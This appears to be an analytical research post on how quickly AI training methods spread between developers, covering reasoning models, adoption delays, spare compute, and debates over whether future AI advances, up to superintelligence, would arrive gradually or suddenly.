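Reasoning models are the fastest recent case of a large gain spreading between companies. OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with weights that anyone could download and a paper explaining how it trained the model.

| Developer | First public reasoning model | Months after o1 |
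|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 |
| Mistral | Magistral, June 2025 | 9 |

Meta was slower to follow, and its Llama family still had no clear reasoning model in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

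Epoch AI also estimated the size of the improvement by fitting a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores on difficult science and mathematics questions. It then used the curve to calculate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its reasoning counterpart. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gain was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with a plausible range from 1 to 100 times. Turning GPT-4o into a reasoning model probably took less than 20% extra training compute.

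Only some of that gain comes from better training. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain for Anthropic's models to reasoning training and half to longer answers. (The halves are on a logarithmic scale, so each is a gain of about 3.2-fold.) This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times as long, which takes more compute every time someone uses the model. The benefit was also uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and barely higher scores on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

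The nine months between OpenAI's release and Mistral's are too short to smooth out a gain of this size. If that period is the rise time and everything else improves threefold a year, average efficiency would grow about 24-fold in the year centred on the midpoint, or about eightfold counting only the half of the gain that comes from training. This fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models started from a higher level than the models before them.

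Training on human preferences is probably the best comparison for judging whether developers have become faster at copying, since it also starts from a finished model. OpenAI introduced its instruction-following models in January 2022, Anthropic described a similarly trained model in April, and DeepMind followed with Sparrow in September. The third developer was eight months behind the first, compared with two months in 2024. That is a considerable reduction, but it is based on one pair of cases, and more companies were able to respond in 2024.

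The dates in the table measure how long other companies took to follow, which is much shorter than the time since the idea appeared. Researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which led to o1. OpenAI therefore spent at least ten months on work that its competitors could not see, and getting from the 2022 idea to o1 took more than two and a half years.

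The followers' dates are uncertain as well. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. DeepSeek must have had a working version of R1 before it finished V3, so its internal lag was shorter than the four months between o1 and the public release of R1.

### Code, clusters and AI agents

A developer can often start from someone else's code, as the early users of LLaMA's design did. Downloadable weights help even more, because they prove that a method works at full size. Larger clusters shorten tests and may remove much of the wait for a big enough training run.

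AI agents could speed up the engineering. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop at the Georgetown University research centre, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. The public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, provides some direct evidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Codex contributors completed very large pieces of work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. These figures show faster programming on one project, but that may not lead to faster adoption of new training methods.

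Faster programming would matter for methods like hyper-connections. DeepSeek's version adds less than 1% to the number of operations but made training 7 to 27% slower in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because the chips spend time moving the extra streams in and out of memory. Their own simplified version slowed training at the largest width by 22.5% with standard PyTorch code and by 2.4% with code written specially for the chip. A developer without that specialized code could reasonably decide that a slightly lower loss was not worth the extra time.

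Other delays come from methods interfering with each other. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that multi-head latent attention did worse than grouped-query attention when trained with Muon, although multi-head latent attention and Muon had each already worked in other companies' models. Having Muon update each attention head's parameters separately closed the gap. Papers on either method alone would not have revealed the problem, which could be found only by training with both.

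Developers also still test a method in smaller models before using it in a large one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared Kimi Delta Attention with Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the developers then chose it for a model with 80 billion parameters. An agent can prepare and monitor such a comparison, but training the models still takes time.

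### The time that agents cannot remove

Training a leading model takes about three months, and one to two years pass between major releases, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a developer starts a run every year, a new method waits six months on average for the next run. Adding three months of training makes the average delay nine months before anyone can use the resulting model, even if testing takes no time. Muon, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention all took nine months to reach a large model, though this may be a coincidence. When there are many developers, the first to adopt a method should usually wait less than the average developer.

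Some methods, such as reasoning training and sparse attention, avoid most of this wait because developers can add them to an existing model. This helps explain how reasoning training spread so quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by November it had used further training to convert the model's 24 remaining full-attention layers to sparse attention. But a new optimizer brings its main benefit only if a developer uses it from the start of pretraining.

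Training time isn't a fixed limit either. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought used this trade-off to examine what would happen if AI systems took over AI research entirely. In its central estimate, efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Accounting for retraining raises that to six, because the company uses one of the doublings to shorten its training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

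The delay is larger if research speeds up before companies have shortened their training runs. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day run, Forethought found that retraining stretched the whole process from 5 months to 16. With a 30-day run, retraining roughly doubled the time instead of tripling it. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) likewise treats training time as an obstacle that would slow progress but not necessarily stop it. These are models of a hypothetical future, and their makers describe the parameters as very uncertain. They are relevant to adoption lags because developers choose the length of a training run, and shortening it has drawbacks.

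Delays are harder to shorten when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. In an Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Similarly, more chips let an AI company run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for any result that determines the next experiment.

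Coordination is another limit. A million AI researchers help only if they avoid duplicating each other's work and can combine their results. Trammell expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and logs without years of training, but warns that copies of one model also share its biases. How much coordination matters is an open question, which Trammell suggests studying by giving increasingly large teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small GPT-2-like model faster.

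Suppose a method now takes 18 months to reach a large model, with 12 spent on programming, small experiments and decisions, and six on large tests and training. AI agents that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to about seven months, and even infinitely fast agents would cut it only to six.

Running more experiments in parallel may increase the number of methods researchers can test each year more than it shortens the wait for any one of them. That would partly offset the smoothing lost to faster adoption. If four times as many inventions arrived each year and each spread in a quarter of the time, as many would overlap as before, and the typical fluctuation would stay the same. This holds only for inventions of similar size, because many small improvements would not smooth out one very large one.

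The programming and deciding stage is probably also where developers differ most, because it depends on their staff, existing code and willingness to take risks. Leading companies take similar amounts of time to train a model. If agents shortened the programming and deciding stage for everyone, developers would adopt a breakthrough at closer to the same time. More of the remaining delay would then be common to all of them, and a common delay postpones a jump in efficiency without making it more gradual.

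## Whether the next major method would arrive gradually

The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and developers took years to reach the sizes that showed most of it. The next major method might reach those sizes sooner. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that scaling up took most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, and that developers who have already scaled up could quickly use a new method in a very large training run. He makes this point as part of an argument against the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be far off because it needs a new kind of method.

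The claim about the five years is only roughly right. Doubts that a huge language model would be worth the money helped delay GPT-3, and the wait from GPT-3 to ChatGPT had little to do with pretraining compute. A new method could face similar doubts and need similar work after pretraining, however many chips were available.

Alexander estimates when such a method might appear using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer a situation has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual form, if the last comparable advance came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. This estimate is very rough because the rule uses only the date of the last advance.

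### The same gain over five years or in one

Spare compute is existing computing capacity that companies could switch to a new method at once. They now use it to train, test and run their models, and would have to give up some of that work.

Suppose a new method improves on the transformer as Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer improved on the LSTM. The new method's compute-equivalent gain then rises by 73% each time the training run grows 4.1-fold. Suppose also that the two methods are equally efficient at 10²³ FLOP. The table compares a case where the largest possible training run is 10²³ FLOP when the new method appears with one where it is already about 10²⁶ FLOP.

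| Years after the invention | Largest run without spare compute (FLOP) | Gain without spare compute | Gain with spare compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 | 1.0 (in a test at 10²³) |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 | 15 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 15 | 15 |

The method and its final gain are the same with or without spare compute. If other improvements raise efficiency threefold a year, total efficiency grows about 5.2-fold a year for five years without spare compute. With spare compute, it grows about 46-fold in one year and threefold in each of the other four. The performance of frontier models provides no advance warning, because a model trained with 10²³ FLOP is much worse than existing models trained with a thousand times as much.

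The size of the jump depends on the amount of compute at which the two methods are equally efficient. If that point were 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, the same large run would bring only a 2.6-fold gain, which is less than a year of ordinary progress.

### Obstacles to an early large run

Someone first has to notice that the method is worth a large run. In the example, the new method would look six times less efficient than the transformer in a test at 10²¹ FLOP, so a developer who tested only at that size would drop it. Tests at several sizes would show the gap closing, and developers have had scaling laws to guide such tests since 2020. But small runs can make a method look better or worse than it would at scale, since HybridNorm broke down only in larger models and the Chinchilla correction helped only in larger runs.

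A test can also measure the wrong thing. Measuring only pretraining loss would have missed o3's improvement over GPT-4o, much of which Lorica attributes to reinforcement learning.

Chips and software that suit the transformer are another obstacle to a new method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that engineers could speed up a careless first implementation of a training method perhaps 20-fold, and that a threefold speedup might still be available after many months of work. If the transformer's code is already close to its limit, a method that needs 15 times fewer operations would at first take longer to train than the transformer. After those months of work, it would be about five times faster. The FLOP needed for training would still drop suddenly, but the cost would fall more gradually. Hardware designed around the transformer could lengthen this delay, and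 AI agents that write chip code could shorten it.

Alexander expects that developers won't risk new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from where it left off. So although he supplies the spare-compute argument, he predicts that the trend will continue without a jump.

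That prediction depends on the old method stalling before the new one takes over. If a better method goes unused while transformers keep improving, the unrealised gain grows. In the example, if compute grew at its usual rate, each year of disuse would add 73% to the eventual jump. Reluctance to adopt a new method therefore delays a breakthrough without making it more gradual.

The cost of failure is also a weak reason to hold back when the expected gain is this large. If a failed attempt wastes half of a training budget, and gains and losses are again measured on a logarithmic scale, trying for a 15-fold gain is worthwhile on average unless the chance of failure is above about 80%. Only one developer has to try. If ten companies with large clusters each had an independent 10% chance of trying the method in a given year, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. The harder problem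 is probably recognising which of many proposals is worth trying.

OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 may show the effect of spare compute. According to gw, the company applied two years of stored-up research and then quickly scaled up, which would explain the steep fall in loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured. But that was ordinary research, which OpenAI presumably already trusted. An unfamiliar method would need more testing before anyone used it in a run of that size.

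Policy could create a similar backlog. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can show better safeguards. Lorica reports a drawback, which is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. If they did, the first large run after the limit rose would include all those improvements at once.

### A different kind of AI, on very little compute

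In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects a far more abrupt change than the one in the example. He argues that language models will never reach superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people in essentially every field), but that a different kind of algorithm will. Once this algorithm does anything impressive, he thinks researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to make it superintelligent, which would take between zero and two years.

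Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists and that nobody has found it yet. The main evidence is the human brain. Byrnes describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets with brains of that one design, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for rockets.

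Byrnes also expects the new algorithm to need very little compute. Training it to human level might take a single gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Researchers could then repeat experiments quickly, and tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system. Byrnes mostly defends this estimate elsewhere, and it rests on disputed opinions about what the brain computes.

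The final stretch, from human level to far beyond it, would be short because of how the system would learn. A language model gets much of its ability by imitating human text, which brings it close to human level quickly but helps less beyond that. Byrnes compares the new algorithm to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had to learn from scratch, but once it could match a skilled human, it needed little more than extra training to far surpass one.

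An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where a lot of money is at stake, but offers a few possible exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved at the time despite a million-dollar prize and might have turned out to have a short, elegant proof.

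The proof that arrived in November 2026 consists of 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist, but for now the example does little to support the idea that hard problems have simple answers.

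### Weak versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Researchers could combine it with language models, making it part of the existing trend and perhaps steepening that trend. Early versions would also waste a lot of compute. Greenblatt expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

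Byrnes's low estimate of the compute required strengthens this reply, because the less compute the finished method needs, the earlier an inefficient version of it should become useful. Suppose the finished method needs 10²² FLOP and the largest possible run is 10²⁶ FLOP. A version 10,000 times less efficient could then reach the same ability on a large cluster. Closing that gap would take more than eight years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and four years even if it improved tenfold a year.

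But this works only if more compute can make up for what the early version lacks, and some flaws ruin a method at any size. For example, more compute would not have given the 2014 translator a larger vocabulary.

Greenblatt also objects that a simple core does not mean quick development. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the essentials of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to develop them. Progress in the board-game comparison also looks slower on closer inspection, since programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability at chess and Go. Greenblatt measures that range in standard deviations, which describe how widely players differ in skill. A skilled player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from skilled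 to strongly superhuman takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute.

For general AI near the level of top human experts, Greenblatt expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. The same distance would then take about 38,000 times as much compute, or more than four and a half years if effective compute grew tenfold a year. But if the method worked on one gaming card, a company that already had thousands of times that capacity to spare could make most of the increase immediately.

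Byrnes answers that weak versions will exist but will only do things that language models can already do. The prediction covers only the time between the first impressive results and superintelligence, so it allows for years of unimpressive prototypes beforehand. Byrnes also doubts that partial versions would improve language models. On this view, the cortex's learning algorithm is what matters, and AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. Adding imitation might even hinder learning, because a person who repeats statements without understanding them learns less than one who stops to ask what they mean.

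If researchers got stuck, they could draw on some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain. Byrnes also cannot think of anything that would slow the final stage by allowing impressive results but blocking superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt suggests the slow work of raising efficiency from perhaps a thousandth of the brain's to the brain's level.

One argument for gradual arrival is that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, which suggests that the brain's algorithm has many parts that help on their own. Researchers who found half of them would then have something valuable. A counterargument in the same discussion is that engineers developed the modern steam engine step by step, but someone copying a finished engine part by part might have nothing that works until the last part is in place. The order in which researchers discover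 the parts may therefore matter as much as the number of parts.

Byrnes also argues from the history of language models that developers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, so a new kind of AI should mature quickly too. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. But Byrnes's account of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, includes a 100-fold saving over seven years from better algorithms, code and data together. Byrnes doesn't expect the new kind of AI to depend on data, but the saving is still about 12-fold without the data improvements, and a first version with that much room for improvement would not be close to its limit.

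### Key insights or accumulated improvements

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual AI revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who did not. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated at length whether progress comes from a few key insights or many small improvements.

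Christiano argues from competition that if a technology could transform the world, a slightly worse version should already be very profitable, so someone would build that first. He also argues that as a field grows, any one discovery becomes smaller relative to all the other work. He already thought that the transformer was a smaller advance than AlexNet, and said that within a few years even a clever idea that helped as much as quadrupling compute would be very surprising.

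Yudkowsky expected AGI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Yudkowsky also argued that even if the technology improves gradually, its effects may arrive suddenly. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost the same machine but produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human intelligence but less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano replied that AI developers are trying to make every version useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness.

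The transformer does not fully fit either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's view. In translation, it needed five to six times less training compute than the best single-model rivals, a larger saving than Christiano's factor of four. Yet most of its advantage over older translation systems came from techniques that also improved recurrent networks. Large training runs give Yudkowsky's view more support, because the older networks probably fell much further behind at that scale.

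Reasoning models are a more recent test. Epoch AI's central estimate was that they gave the same benefit as ten times as much pretraining compute, well above Christiano's limit. Training accounted for a factor of only about 3.2, and longer answers accounted for the rest. nostalgebraist suggests that the same method also explains why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's. If that is right, a major method arrived when compute was plentiful and sped up progress for years, although Epoch AI's data suggest that the level of capability also jumped.

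Christiano did accept that spare compute could produce a sudden change, for example if existing methods stopped improving at 10²⁵ FLOP, researchers could use 10³⁰, and a new method brought more than a tenfold gain. With the exponents from the earlier example, a method that broke even at 10²⁵ would be almost 90 times as efficient at 10³⁰. Christiano thought this scenario unlikely because developers would already be using their compute productively. Developers do not have spare compute in this sense today, because language models still improve with scale, but they could if the models stopped improving while companies kept building data centres.

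Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a possible sign. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy was growing by 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before AI ended the world at 40% if little time remained and 65% otherwise. These are slightly different events, and the proof was joint work by Alpöge and Claude. If the events are treated as the same, the proof favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of between 1.2 and 2, which should change people's views very little.

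### Observations that would favour each side

Greenblatt and Christiano's view would gain support if the next major method proved useful in hybrids with existing methods. Google Translate, for example, combined a transformer with a recurrent network for years, and the largest public state-space models also use attention. If the new method first appears as a few layers inside a language model and developers gradually extend it, its benefits will probably arrive over several years. Greenblatt and Christiano's view would also gain support if the first impressive results needed a very large cluster and later versions became steadily cheaper.

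A method that loses to transformers in small tests but catches up quickly as the runs grow would be evidence for a sudden arrival. The key number is the run size at which it would overtake them. If this is a thousandth of the largest possible run, as in the example, one company could release most of the gain within months. A small team that matched its best contemporary rivals with a tenth of the compute would also count against Christiano's view, particularly in an area where companies already spend heavily.

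Byrnes's scenario is harder to check in advance. If the new algorithm stays unimpressive until the last two years before superintelligence, both Byrnes and a sceptic would expect a lack of promising prototypes today. The scenario would become less likely if a brain-inspired system did valuable work that language models could not, but then improved only slowly over several more years of well-funded research.
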